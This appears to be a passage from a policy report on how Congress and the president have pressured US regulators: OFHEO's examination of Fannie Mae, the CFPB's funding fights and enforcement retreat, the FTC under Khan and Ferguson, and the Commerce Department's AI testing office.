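In 1998, Fannie Mae faced a $440 million expense because falling interest rates had led borrowers to repay their loans early. Recording all of it would have pushed earnings below the minimum for executive bonuses. Managers recorded $240 million, against the outside auditor's advice. They also made a change in the accounting for tax credits, worth nearly $109 million after tax, that they had planned for 1999. A last adjustment from a reserve brought earnings to exactly $3.23 a share, the level that triggered the maximum bonus. Raines received more than $90 million over the six years to 2003, of which more than $52 million depended on earnings targets.

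Other investigators agreed more about the accounting problems than about who was to blame. In February 2006 Fannie Mae published a review that former senator Warren Rudman and a law firm had conducted for its board. They found serious accounting failures but no proof that Raines knew the practices broke the rules in significant ways. In 2012 a federal judge dismissed shareholders' fraud claims against him.

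On 23 May 2006, OFHEO (2006) announced that Fannie Mae would pay $400 million to settle with OFHEO and the SEC. That is less than a third of the $1.3 billion the company expected to spend in 2005 and 2006 on correcting its accounts and on related investigations and lawsuits. Fannie Mae also had to make corrections in 81 areas and accept a limit on the growth of its mortgage holdings, according to OFHEO's *2006 Performance and Accountability Report* (2006).

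### How much the pressure delayed

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | OFHEO opens the special examination |
| April 2004 | Inspector general receives the request that Fannie Mae had drafted |
| 17 September 2004 | OFHEO publishes its first findings |
| 22 September 2004 | Report of the Senate panel's $10 million condition |
| November 2004 | Congress settles for a non-binding call to dismiss the director |
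| December 2004 | The SEC orders Fannie Mae to correct its accounts, and Raines leaves |
| May 2006 | Final report and $400 million settlement |

The 2004 campaign seems to have barely delayed the examination. OFHEO published its findings about five months after the inspector general received the request, and the SEC largely confirmed them three months later. Removing Falcon would probably not have ended the examination, since he left in 2005 and an acting director oversaw much of the remaining work, according to OFHEO's annual report to Congress.

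Once the accounting problems were public, Fannie Mae also lost some of its power in Congress, much as Gordon and Hafer's model would suggest. In November 2004 Daniel Mudd, the chief operating officer, wrote to Raines that "the old political reality was that we always won". The Senate Banking Committee, a different committee from the one that had threatened OFHEO's funding, took up the case against the company. Its *The OFHEO Report of the Special Examination of Fannie Mae* (2006) records a hearing held three weeks after the settlement.

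The pressure on OFHEO probably did more damage in the decade before the special examination. Congress wanted the office to finish its main rule on how much capital the companies must hold by the end of 1994, but it did not finish until 2001. Fannie Mae's accounting manipulation went on for five years before OFHEO opened the examination, which was prompted by a scandal at Freddie Mac. A better-funded office might have acted sooner. But the capital rule was technically difficult, and Fannie Mae's board and outside auditor had not stopped the manipulation either, despite having far better access than OFHEO. OFHEO supervised only these two companies, and both paid the levy and lobbied, so there is no unaffected firm to compare them with and nobody can say how much of the delay was due to Congress.

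Legislation took longer still. In October 2003, Congress was already considering a bill to move supervision of the companies to the Treasury, and the inspector general suspended one of his inquiries because of the bill. OFHEO was still asking for stronger legal powers in 2006, when it announced the report in *Fannie Mae Facade*. Fannie Mae's resistance was one cause of the delay, but members of Congress also disagreed about how large the companies should be and how much they should do for poorer home buyers.

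### The change of regulator in 2008

Congress passed the Housing and Economic Recovery Act in July 2008, when falling house prices were already threatening both companies. The act replaced OFHEO with the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which has stronger powers over the companies' capital and the authority to take control of them. FHFA still charges the firms it supervises, but its director sets the amount, and under the act the money is not appropriated funds. An appropriations committee can therefore no longer hold back $10 million to force out a director. Two years later Congress moved further from the levy model when it created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is funded by the central bank.

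An agency that sets its own levy can overcharge or waste money without a yearly review. Congress can still call FHFA's director to a hearing or rewrite the act, but it would have to pass a new law to reduce the agency's income.

The reform came too late to show whether a regulator with secure funding could have kept Fannie Mae sound. On 6 September 2008, less than six weeks after the act became law, FHFA took control of both companies, and the Treasury eventually put about $190 billion into them. One of the agency's first orders was to stop all lobbying. While FHFA controls them, neither company can run a campaign like Fannie Mae's against OFHEO.

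## The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which polices banks, lenders and debt collectors to protect consumers, has been a much longer test of secure funding than Fannie Mae's new regulator was. Since it opened in 2011, it has drawn its money from the Federal Reserve, without annual appropriations from Congress.

### Money from the central bank

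Congress created the Bureau in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, its response to the financial crisis. Under the act, the Bureau's director decides how much money the Bureau reasonably needs, and the Federal Reserve must transfer that amount from its "combined earnings", which are mostly interest on the bonds it owns. The act caps the yearly total, and until 2025 the cap was 12 per cent of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. The act also bars the appropriations committees from reviewing the money.

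In its 2010 report on the bill, the Senate Banking Committee explained the decision to fund the bureau outside annual appropriations by pointing to the repeated pressure Congress had put on the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight through its yearly appropriation. The main federal bank regulators were already funded by earnings, fees or insurance premiums, so a consumer agency that relied on annual appropriations would have been the exception.

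Critics object that a single director can spend hundreds of millions of dollars of public money a year without a vote in Congress. The Federal Reserve funds the Bureau and hands its own profits to the Treasury, so taxpayers ultimately bear the Bureau's costs. Defenders reply that the director must report to Congress twice a year, that GAO audits the accounts and that a council of regulators can veto the Bureau's rules. But an official has less reason to fear a hearing when the members holding it cannot cut her budget that year, as the designers of the Dodd-Frank Act intended.

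### Other routes to the Bureau

Opponents in Congress used their other powers. In May 2011, 44 Republican senators, enough to block a nominee, said they would not confirm any director until Congress put the Bureau under annual appropriations and made other changes. The Senate did not confirm the first director, Richard Cordray, until July 2013. The House passed a bill in 2017 that would have ended the Bureau's separate funding, but the Senate never voted on it. That autumn Congress used the Congressional Review Act to overturn a Bureau rule that would have helped bank customers bring class actions, with the vice-president breaking a tie in the Senate.

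The Bureau's funding grew from about $340 million in fiscal 2012 to about $600 million in fiscal 2017, although Republicans controlled the House for all of that time. It also pursued the largest banks. Bank of America agreed in 2014 to refund $727 million to credit card customers, Citibank agreed in 2015 to refund $700 million, and Wells Fargo paid the Bureau a $100 million fine in 2016 for opening accounts without customers' permission. The Bureau announced more than 50 enforcement actions in 2015.

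In November 2017 President Trump made Mick Mulvaney the acting director. As a congressman, Mulvaney had supported a bill to abolish the Bureau. In January 2018 he asked the Federal Reserve for no money for the coming quarter, saying the Bureau could use its $177 million reserve. The Bureau announced 11 enforcement actions that year. Congress had not changed the funding formula, so the fall in enforcement actions must have had another cause, probably the change of leadership. The Bureau still acted against at least one of the largest banks. In April 2018 it and another regulator fined Wells Fargo $1 billion.

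Directors matter even more because the president can dismiss them without cause, a power the Supreme Court confirmed in 2020 when it struck down the Dodd-Frank Act's limit on removing the director. Rohit Chopra, whom President Biden appointed in 2021, added about 100 enforcement staff and obtained $3.7 billion in refunds and fines from Wells Fargo in 2022.

### The constitutional challenge

Payday lenders, which make small, expensive loans due on the borrower's next payday, sued to overturn a Bureau rule. They argued that the Bureau's funding was unconstitutional because it did not count as an appropriation. A federal appeals court agreed in 2022. If that decision had stood, companies could have used the same argument against other Bureau rules and penalties.

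The Supreme Court reversed the lower court and upheld the bureau's funding by seven votes to two in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America* (2024). Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that an appropriation only has to identify a source of public money and the purposes for which officials may spend it, and that the Dodd-Frank Act does both. The lenders challenging the funding complained that the director could choose the amount. Thomas replied that the earliest Congresses had often set a maximum and let officials decide how much of it to spend. Justice Samuel Alito, in dissent, warned that the ruling let an agency pay for its own agenda without congressional control.

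The court held that Congress may fund the Bureau outside the annual appropriations process. It relied partly on the director's freedom to choose the amount, and it did not decide whether a director could choose to take no money.

### The lower cap

Congress lowered the cap on the Bureau's funding a year later. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, but a budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority. In June 2025 Senate Republicans tried to use one to lower the cap to zero, but the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, found that this broke the rules for such bills. Republicans settled on 6.5 per cent, and the bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, passed the Senate by 51 votes to 50.

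The new cap is $466.8 million for fiscal 2026. Under the old 12 per cent limit it would have been about $862 million, so Congress cut the amount the Bureau could draw by 46 per cent in a single law. The Bureau remained outside the yearly appropriations process, and it stayed open during the funding lapse that closed much of the government in October 2025. But that protection depended on a statute, which 51 senators, a House majority and a willing president could change.

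Congress also narrowed the Bureau's reach that spring, again by simple majority. It overturned a rule that would have capped many overdraft fees at large banks and another that would have let the Bureau examine the biggest payment apps, including those of technology companies.

### A director who would not ask

The executive branch acted before Congress did. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, became acting director of the Bureau in February 2025. He told staff to stop work, and he told the Federal Reserve that the Bureau would not take its next funding transfer because the $711.6 million it already held was excessive.

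In November 2025 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, gave the Bureau a broader reason to request no money from the Federal Reserve. It concluded that the "combined earnings" the Bureau can draw on meant profits after interest expenses. Suppose the Federal Reserve earns $100 on its bonds and pays $105 in interest to the banks that keep deposits with it. The Bureau could draw on the $100 if earnings means revenue, but it would have nothing to draw on if earnings means profit, regardless of its funding cap. The Federal Reserve was running at a loss by that measure, so Vought declined to ask for more.

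Three federal judges have rejected this reading, according to Mondaq's *Third District Court Rejects OLC's Interpretation Of CFPB Funding Statute*. They are Amy Berman Jackson in Washington in December 2025, Edward Davila in California in March 2026 and Ann Aiken in Oregon on 25 September 2026. Aiken noted that the government's version deducted only interest, and that it would make the Bureau's budget rise and fall with interest rates. She and Davila also held that the director has a duty to request the money the Bureau needs. Aiken ruled in a case brought by 22 states and the District of Columbia, and she was the first to find that the refusal violated the constitutional separation of powers as well as administrative law (Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director's Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026)).

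Vought's refusal differed in law from a budget cut. Congress controls appropriations, so an agency that receives a smaller one has no legal claim to more. An official who refuses to use money Congress has provided is overriding a statute, which lawyers call impoundment, and the people harmed may be able to sue. The distinction is hard to apply to the Bureau because the act lets the director judge what is "reasonably necessary". Mulvaney's request for nothing in 2018 could be defended as thrift, since he had a reserve and expected to use it. Vought's legal theory would have left the Bureau with no source of money once its reserve ran out.

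### The fight over staff

The National Treasury Employees Union (NTEU), which represents the Bureau's employees, had sued in February 2025 along with several consumer groups. On 28 March Judge Jackson ordered the Bureau to rehire the staff it had dismissed and forbade mass layoffs. A three-judge appeals panel overturned her injunction in August, in a decision that would have let Vought fire up to 90 per cent of the workforce. The full appeals court threw out the panel's ruling in December, according to Bloomberg Government's *Full DC Circuit Will Review Trump's Bid to Dismantle CFPB* (2025), and the ban on layoffs stayed in force.

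In *Motion to Modify the Stay Pending Appeal*, Shumate, McArthur and colleagues (2026) asked the court on the government's behalf to allow a smaller staff reduction. They attached a plan by the Bureau's deputy director that concentrated the cuts on employees who examine and sue companies.

| Division | Posts in 2025 budget | Staff in March 2026 | Staff under the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | 254 | 137 | 50 |
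| Supervision (examinations) | 523 | 350 | 77 |
| Complaints and education | 152 | 127 | 90 |
| Whole Bureau | 1,723 | 1,174 | 556 |

The plan's author wrote that the Bureau could not stay under the new cap without losing staff. Shumate and colleagues told the court that complying with the injunction would cost $677.5 million a year, far above the cap, and that the Bureau would run short of cash by the last quarter of 2026. Three months later, however, in a declaration filed with CFPB and NTEU's *Joint Status Report and Motion for Partial Stay of Proceedings* (2026), the Bureau's chief financial officer said it could keep its current staff "indefinitely" under the cap, provided its spending grew no faster than a standard index of labour costs. He credited savings and voluntary departures.

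Congress's budget cut does not require layoffs on the planned scale. The Bureau can afford roughly twice the 556 employees who would remain under the plan, and the rest of the reduction is the executive branch's choice.

In June 2026 the full appeals court sent the new plan back to Judge Jackson and kept the case (*National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought*, D.C. Circuit, 2026). Both sides then asked her to pause the litigation until there is a permanent director, and she agreed. The injunction stays in place during the pause. If the Senate has not confirmed a director by 3 January 2027, the parties must tell her the next day whether the pause should continue (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB and NTEU Jointly Seek and Obtain Stay of Litigation*, 2026).

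### Dropped cases and cancelled refunds

The injunction protected jobs but left the Bureau's leaders largely free to decide which companies to pursue. By the end of 2025 they had dismissed or withdrawn from 19 public lawsuits, resolved seven and kept eight going. They had also ended or softened 22 existing orders, a count that includes promises not to take action. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, published in December 2026, found that the Bureau had dropped 57 per cent of its enforcement cases and closed 83 per cent of its open examinations. It had started one new case under its new priorities, compared with 8 to 56 a year in the past.

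Some of the largest financial companies in the country benefited. Popular Information's *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers*, an article in a newsletter hostile to the cuts, lists several of them:

- The Bureau had accused Capital One of misleading savers and so avoiding more than $2 billion in interest. It dropped the suit in February 2025, about six weeks after filing it.
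- It dropped a suit against JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and the operator of Zelle, a payment network, over fraud on the network.
- It released Navy Federal Credit Union from refunding $80.2 million in overdraft fees, and Toyota's lending arm from paying $48 million to car buyers. Navy Federal had already paid its $15 million fine.

The one new case was against Synapse, a financial technology company that could not account for $60 million to $90 million of customers' deposits. Synapse was bankrupt, and the Bureau fined it $1. Even a token fine can let customers claim from a fund the Bureau keeps for victims.

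The lower cap cannot explain the dropped lawsuits, because the Capital One case ended more than four months before Congress lowered the cap. There is also no public evidence that a committee asked for any of these decisions. The Bureau's leaders said that Chopra had relied on novel legal theories, that some cases duplicated work by state attorneys general, and that the Bureau should concentrate on fraud with identifiable victims. There is also reason to be suspicious of a suit filed in the last days of an administration, and New York's attorney general later sued both Capital One and Zelle's operator. But the argument about identifiable victims is hard to reconcile with the cancelled refunds, since Navy Federal's overcharged members were easy to identify.

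Each side accuses the other of selective enforcement. The Bureau closed about 40 per cent of its pending investigations in the year to June 2026, according to National Law Review's *CFPB's Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift*. One of those investigations was into Credova, which finances gun purchases. The Bureau's leaders said their predecessors had targeted the company unconstitutionally. Outsiders cannot check such claims without the investigation files.

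The Bureau's planned cuts to examinations fall mainly on companies that are not banks, such as debt collectors and payday lenders. It carried out 107 examinations in 2024 and scheduled 64 for 2026. The number for banks and credit unions, which it examines only if they have more than $10 billion in assets, is set to fall from 46 to 42, and the number for other companies from 61 to 22.

Large banks will probably still get much lighter examinations. The Bureau used to send eight examiners to each examination for eight weeks. At that rate, 64 examinations would take 4,096 weeks of work, or nearly 55 weeks a year for each of the 75 examiners in the plan. The plan therefore depends on smaller teams and shorter visits.

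### Comparing two kinds of funding

Researchers do not seem to have directly compared enforcement under insulated and appropriated funding. The Bureau is a poor subject for such a comparison because it has had the same kind of funding since it opened. The SEC, which depends on Congress for its funding every year, offers a rough contrast. Its enforcement actions fell from 456 in fiscal 2025 to 348 in fiscal 2026, and the money it won fell by about 59 per cent (Legal 500's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results For Fiscal Year 2026* (2026)). About 45 of the 348 actions came from a sweep over allegedly false filings, the sort of case that Velikonja found had inflated earlier totals.

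The Bureau, whose funding is insulated, retreated much further than the SEC, whose funding is not, under the same president. This does not show that insulation made matters worse, because the Bureau has one director rather than a commission and was a particular target of the administration. But it is evidence against the idea that secure funding is enough to keep a regulator at work.

Vought went further in July 2026, when he told a House panel that his own agency should not "exist in its current form" and urged members to restrict its funding and powers (Hill 2026, *'Bind Our Agency': Vought Urges House To Curb CFPB Powers*). Congressional dominance theory does not fit such a director, because threatening to cut the budget does not pressure an official who wants it cut.

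Vought reached the legal time limit for an acting director on 1 August, and his deputy, Mark Paoletta, took over. The Senate Banking Committee approved the president's nominee, Brian Johnson, by 13 votes to 11 in September (Mondaq's *Senate Banking Committee Advances Brian Johnson's Nomination To Lead CFPB*). But the Bureau still had no confirmed director when GAO reported in December. Its staff fell by almost 40 per cent in the 18 months to July.

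Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Starting in January, the new majorities can call the Bureau's head to hearings, but they will find it hard to make the Bureau enforce the law. Raising the cap on its funding needs the president's signature, and a higher cap would not oblige a director to open a case. Appropriators can use report language to press the FTC or the SEC for more enforcement, but they cannot do the same with the Bureau because it is funded outside annual appropriations. That arrangement, which protected the Bureau from hostile committees in 2011, now limits what supportive committees can do.

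## The Federal Trade Commission and large firms since 2021

The FTC has never had the secure funding that Congress gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, so the FTC's critics in Congress could use the annual budget, hearings and subpoenas against it. From January 2023 a Republican majority in the House opposed the FTC's Democratic chair, Lina Khan, whom President Biden had appointed in June 2021. Democrats held the Senate and the White House for another two years, so House Republicans could investigate Khan but could not pass a law against her. In January 2025 President Trump made Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner, chairman in her place. The House turned against Khan two years before the presidency changed hands, so the effects of the two changes can be compared.

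### The Twitter inquiry

The FTC had supervised Twitter's handling of personal data since 2011, when the company settled charges over two data breaches by accepting a consent order, which the agency can enforce with fines. In 2019 Twitter admitted that it had targeted advertisements using phone numbers and email addresses that users had supplied for security. The FTC imposed a stricter 20-year order in May 2022. The vote was unanimous, and the two Republican commissioners called the order an "excellent settlement", according to a letter from Senator Ed Markey's office.

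Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and many of its staff soon left, including the chief privacy officer. The Washington Times (2023) reported that by early March the FTC had sent the company 12 letters containing more than 350 demands. The FTC asked for internal communications about Musk and the names of all journalists to whom Twitter had opened its records.

On 10 March 2023 Jim Jordan, the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, and Senator Ted Cruz asked Khan for the FTC's documents on the investigation and its communications about Twitter with the White House and outside groups. In their letter (House Judiciary Committee, 2023), they accused the FTC of abusing its authority and threatening free speech, and said the investigation had followed pressure from Democrats in Congress. Seven Democratic senators had urged the FTC in November 2022 to act against Twitter and to consider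 penalties for individual executives.

The dates weaken the claim that those senators started the investigation. A week before they wrote, an FTC spokesperson said the agency was following events at Twitter "with deep concern." The agency demanded journalists' names in December, five days after one writer posted that a team had "extensive, unfiltered access" to Twitter's internal systems. Khan told Jordan in a February 2024 reply that her staff needed to know whether outsiders could see users' private information. Former employees testified that Musk had reportedly ordered full access for one outsider and that Twitter's security staff had stepped in to limit it. FTC staff then asked no more questions on that subject.

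Khan's account is a good defence of the question about outsiders, but it does not explain why the FTC needed internal communications about Musk in general. Jordan therefore had better grounds for objecting to that demand.

The House Judiciary Committee obtained documents from the FTC, but there is no sign that it stopped the agency's investigation of Twitter. The committee issued a subpoena in April 2023, which an FTC spokesman called unnecessary because the agency had already offered briefings. On 14 February 2024, the House Judiciary Committee (2024) complained that the FTC had produced only one document in ten months. After committee staff raised the possibility of contempt proceedings, the FTC sent 391 more documents on 21 February. Khan wrote that her staff had been preparing further information before Jordan's latest letter. The investigation was still open on 21 February, according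 to Bloomberg's *Musk Almost Violated FTC Privacy Order Before Twitter Staff Stopped Him* (2024). Twitter, which Musk had renamed X, had asked a court to end the 2022 privacy order, but lost.

In October 2024 Jordan's staff alleged in a second report, described in the House Judiciary Committee's *Biden-Harris FTC Chair Lina Khan 'Weaponized' Agency Against Elon Musk* (2024), that Khan had called for an immediate vote on the 2022 order days after Musk's deal to buy Twitter became public. She may have hurried the vote, but the order concerned conduct from years before Musk bought the company, and both Republican commissioners supported it.

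Like Hatch in the Microsoft audit, Jordan had no home-state link to the company, because he represents an Ohio district and Twitter was then based in San Francisco. His interest in the case was party politics rather than local jobs.

### Two oil mergers

In October 2023 Exxon Mobil agreed to buy Pioneer Natural Resources for $64.5 billion, and Chevron agreed to buy Hess for $53 billion. Twenty-three Democratic senators urged the FTC to block both deals. The FTC allowed them on the condition that Pioneer's founder, Scott Sheffield, and Hess's chief executive, John Hess, stay off the buyers' boards. It approved each settlement by three votes to two, according to American Action Forum's *FTC Leveraged Merger Authority to Extort Consent Agreements*, a critical account.

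The FTC alleged that Sheffield had encouraged American producers and OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, to limit output and so raise prices. The merger agreement required Exxon to seek a board seat for him, which would have given him a larger platform. The Democratic majority argued that the deal itself threatened competition because his appointment was part of it. Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, the other Republican commissioner, replied that the merger would hardly change market concentration, whatever Sheffield had done. In the Hess case, Ferguson argued that the companies would have won in court but settled because the FTC could hold up a $53 billion merger.

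In autumn 2024 Jordan and Senator Mike Lee asked Khan for documents about both settlements and a briefing on the FTC's authority to keep people off company boards. They wrote that neither merger threatened competition and that the FTC had acted "due to political pressure from Democrats in Congress", according to Fox Business' *Republican lawmakers press FTC's Khan on energy sector merger scrutiny*. The FTC's Democratic majority still made both orders final in January 2025, days before Trump's inauguration.

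Holyoak also thought the majority wanted to appease its political allies after finding no grounds to sue. That is possible, but the senators had asked the FTC to block the mergers, and it had not. Khan had also long favored stricter merger enforcement than her predecessors, so she may have needed no prompting.

### The Oversight Committee's report and the budget

The House Oversight Committee began its own investigation in 2023, after the Republican commissioner Christine Wilson resigned in protest at Khan's leadership. It requested documents on subjects including Amazon's proposed purchase of iRobot and the FTC's contacts with foreign regulators, and its staff interviewed five senior officials. In *The Federal Trade Commission Under Chair Lina Khan* (2024), published five days before the presidential election, the committee's Republican staff concluded that she had put the agency at the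 service of the White House, its allies in Congress and activist groups, and warned against giving her another term.

The report was partisan, but public facts support part of its case. President Biden had put Khan on a White House competition council, and she said in a speech that the FTC was at the forefront of a "whole-of-government effort" on competition. The FTC still made the oil orders final 11 weeks after the report. Khan left the commission after Trump took office, as former chairs customarily do when a new president replaces them.

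House appropriators later took up two complaints from the Oversight staff's report. The 2025 appropriations bill contained riders against the FTC's rule on car dealers and its cooperation with foreign competition authorities. Khan had left by then, but the riders might have stopped a later chair from following her example.

The budget cut is also hard to explain as a punishment. Congress made it for fiscal 2026, after Khan had left and an ally of the majority had taken over the agency. Congress approved exactly the sum Trump had requested.

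### The FTC under a new president

Under Ferguson the FTC withdrew several of Khan's orders but continued some of her largest cases.

| Matter | Under Khan | Under Ferguson |
|---|---|---|
| Exxon and Chevron mergers | Barred two executives from the buyers' boards | Lifted both bans |
| Twitter's privacy order | Investigated whether the company was obeying it | Invited comments on X's request to end it |
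| Rytr, an AI writing tool | Barred it from offering a service that generates reviews | Set the order aside |
| Amazon's subscriptions | Sued in 2023 | Obtained a $2.5 billion judgment |

The FTC set aside both oil orders on 17 July 2025, according to MLex's *Chevron-Hess, Exxon-Pioneer final orders reopened and set aside by US FTC* (2025). The agency held that the Exxon complaint described no violation of merger law. Sheffield had no legal standing to ask for the change, so the FTC acted on its own authority, with Exxon's consent. Public Citizen (2025), a consumer group, had called the reopening of the Chevron case part of a campaign of "corporate clemency".

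Jordan and Lee got the outcome they wanted, but their letter probably did not cause it. Ferguson and Holyoak had dissented from both settlements before the two lawmakers wrote. Trump had fired the two Democratic commissioners in March 2025, and the vote on the Exxon order was 3-0. Even if the Democrats had stayed, a Republican in Khan's old seat would have given Republicans a 3-2 majority.

Presidential influence is clearer in the Rytr case. A 2024 FTC order settled claims that customers could use the company's software to write fake reviews. The FTC set the order aside in December 2025. Bensur (2026) explains in *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order* that the agency found the original complaint legally inadequate and said the order burdened AI innovation, in conflict with Trump's executive order and AI Action Plan. Ferguson had opposed the settlement in 2024, so he may have wanted the same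 result anyway, but the FTC cited the president's policy as a reason for releasing a specific company.

X asked the FTC in 2026 to cancel the Twitter order or end it that year. It argued that the people responsible for the old failures had left and that it now had a strong privacy programme, according to the FTC (2026). Senators Markey, Richard Blumenthal and Ron Wyden wrote in July that X had not come close to showing that the order was obsolete or unfair, according to MediaPost's *Senators Urge FTC To Reject Musk Bid To Cancel Ad-Targeting Snafu Order* (2026). The California Business & Consumer Services Agency (2026) warned that ending the order would look like a political pardon. The FTC does not appear to have announced a decision.

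Ferguson has also threatened companies himself. In August 2025 he warned Google that it might be breaking the law if Gmail was filtering out Republican fundraising emails but letting Democratic ones through. His sources included a comment filed for the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators. Reason's *Donald Trump's Antitrust Enforcers Continue Their Harassment Campaign Against Google* (2025) reports that when the magazine tried to reproduce the test behind a press report he cited, Gmail flagged neither email. Google said that it applied its filters equally and that an outside blocklist had included the Republican fundraising platform after campaigns sent unsolicited messages. Senators can thus press an agency through their party's campaign organization, without a hearing or a letter from any member.

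Vacancies on the commission have also helped companies. After the firings and Holyoak's departure, Ferguson and Mark Meador were the only commissioners left. In July 2026 they disagreed about IonQ's $1.8 billion purchase of SkyWater Technology, a chip manufacturer. Ferguson wanted to approve conditions that staff had negotiated, while Meador thought there was too little evidence of harm. The 1-1 vote left the FTC unable to act, and the deal closed on 1 August without conditions, according to Mondaq's *The FTC's Two-Commissioner Deadlock's Impact On Antitrust Policy*. The Senate can't fill a seat until the president nominates someone.

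### The power to dismiss commissioners

The FTC's founding law allowed a president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump gave none of these reasons when he dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya in 2025. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Slaughter in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding rules, judges companies and sues them, and that the president must be able to dismiss the officials who do this work. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had protected the FTC's commissioners. It left open whether the same rule applies to the Federal Reserve.

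Roberts argued that independence from the president often makes an agency more obedient to Congress. He quoted a 2001 article in which Justice Elena Kagan, who had not yet joined the Court, wrote that such insulation "will tend to enhance Congress's own authority". Kagan joined the dissent by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who wrote that independence had been centrally important to Congress when it created these agencies, and that ordinary Americans and regulated companies had relied on it.

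If Roberts and the younger Kagan are right, the ruling weakens congressional committees. Before 2025, a commissioner who angered the president could normally finish a seven-year term but still had to justify the agency's budget to Congress every year. Now the president can fire a commissioner the same day for following a committee against the president's wishes, while Congress needs months and a new law to cut the agency's budget. Nearly all the research on congressional influence over the FTC covers years when commissioners had legal protection from removal, so its estimates may overstate committees' influence today.

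At a Senate hearing in April 2026, Ferguson denied that White House officials had asked him to take up or drop cases. He acknowledged discussing policy questions before the FTC with White House advisers but would not describe any conversations with Trump (Lima-Strong 2026, *Transcript*). Meador argued in September that the FTC should embrace accountability to the president (Keith 2026, *FTC's Mark Meador Takes a Few Jabs at Lina Khan*). House Republicans had condemned Khan two years earlier for working too closely with the White House.

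Congress had little to do with the FTC's change of direction. Two years of House investigations produced documents and interviews but no visible retreat by the commission. The commission then reversed both oil settlements within six months of Trump's return to office, under a chairman he had chosen. Congress played a small part in those reversals because the Senate had confirmed Meador, the only one of the three commissioners then in office whom Trump had nominated. The House investigations may also have taken up staff time or discouraged Khan from opening cases that nobody outside the agency knows she considered.

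### Demands for new investigations

Members of both parties have also pressed the FTC to pursue Google. In March 2021 the Republican senators Josh Hawley, Mike Lee and Marsha Blackburn called for a hearing on why the agency had failed to enforce antitrust law after investigating the company a decade earlier. They argued that other dominant companies had learned from its inaction that compliance was optional, according to KTTN's *Lawmakers call for judiciary hearing on Obama-Biden FTC's "Sweetheart Deal" with Google*.

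The latest demand came after Google announced in November 2026 that schools that fully disable its AI for students would lose access to its search engine early the next year. In a letter dated 30 November, Representatives Greg Casar, Pramila Jayapal and Becca Balint and 34 other House Democrats asked the Justice Department to investigate whether Google was using its search monopoly to entrench its AI products. They cited the ban on tying, in which a dominant company makes customers accept one product to get another (Common Dreams' *Dems Call for DOJ Probe of Google Effort*). They also asked the FTC to look for unfair or deceptive practices and breaches of students' privacy, according to Townhall's *Dem Lawmakers Accuse Google of Strong-Arming Schools and Demand a Federal Investigation* (2026). Google has said its Gemini chatbot will stay off in schools unless administrators turn it on.

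The FTC may already have been investigating. On 1 December, the day the members publicized their letter, Chris Mufarrige, the head of the FTC's consumer protection work and Trump's nominee for a vacant seat, testified at his confirmation hearing that Google's policy might breach children's privacy law and that the agency took the matter very seriously. He would not discuss non-public investigations (Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*). If the FTC later sues, a researcher who matched letters to cases could wrongly credit the House Democrats with starting the investigation.

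Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress on 3 January 2027 and gain subpoena power. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the investigations members have promised, including inquiries into the chipmaker Nvidia's compliance with export controls and into technology companies that work for the Department of Homeland Security. In many of these, members would question companies and officials without waiting for a regulator to bring a case.

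A subpoena should at least make officials answer. Blumenthal sent three letters over 18 months asking the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, for records about alleged abuses of power, and says he never received a reply. After the election he set a deadline of 4 January, when his party will control the investigations subcommittee, and warned of "alternative measures" if the records did not arrive (TV Technology's *Democratic Senator Sends Warning to FCC Chairman Carr* (2026)). Jordan's experience with the FTC suggests that such threats can make an agency hand over documents. It is harder for a committee to get a case brought, because the president can now dismiss any commissioner who votes for it.

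## The federal bodies that already deal with AI firms

The House Democrats who objected to Google's policy on schools had to write to two agencies for which AI is a small part of their work. Two offices in the Commerce Department deal with AI companies more directly. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models with their developers' consent and cannot penalise anyone. The Bureau of Industry and Security decides which foreign customers may buy the most powerful AI chips, which gives it real power over Nvidia, the leading maker. Both offices get their money from the same annual spending bill and answer to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, rather than to a bipartisan commission.

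### A testing office with $10 million a year

The Biden administration created the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory that develops measurements and technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it, dropping the word "safety". Officials said the new name reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants to write the office into law, said it had kept many of the same functions under both presidents. In 2025 the Center published a comparison of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with leading American ones.

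Congress gave the Center $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). For 2026 this was a ceiling. In the statement accompanying the law, appropriators told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and "up to" $10 million of it on the Center (quoted in Federal Budget IQ). NIST's budget that year also included $663.2 million for local projects that members of Congress had chosen, about 66 times the Center's maximum.

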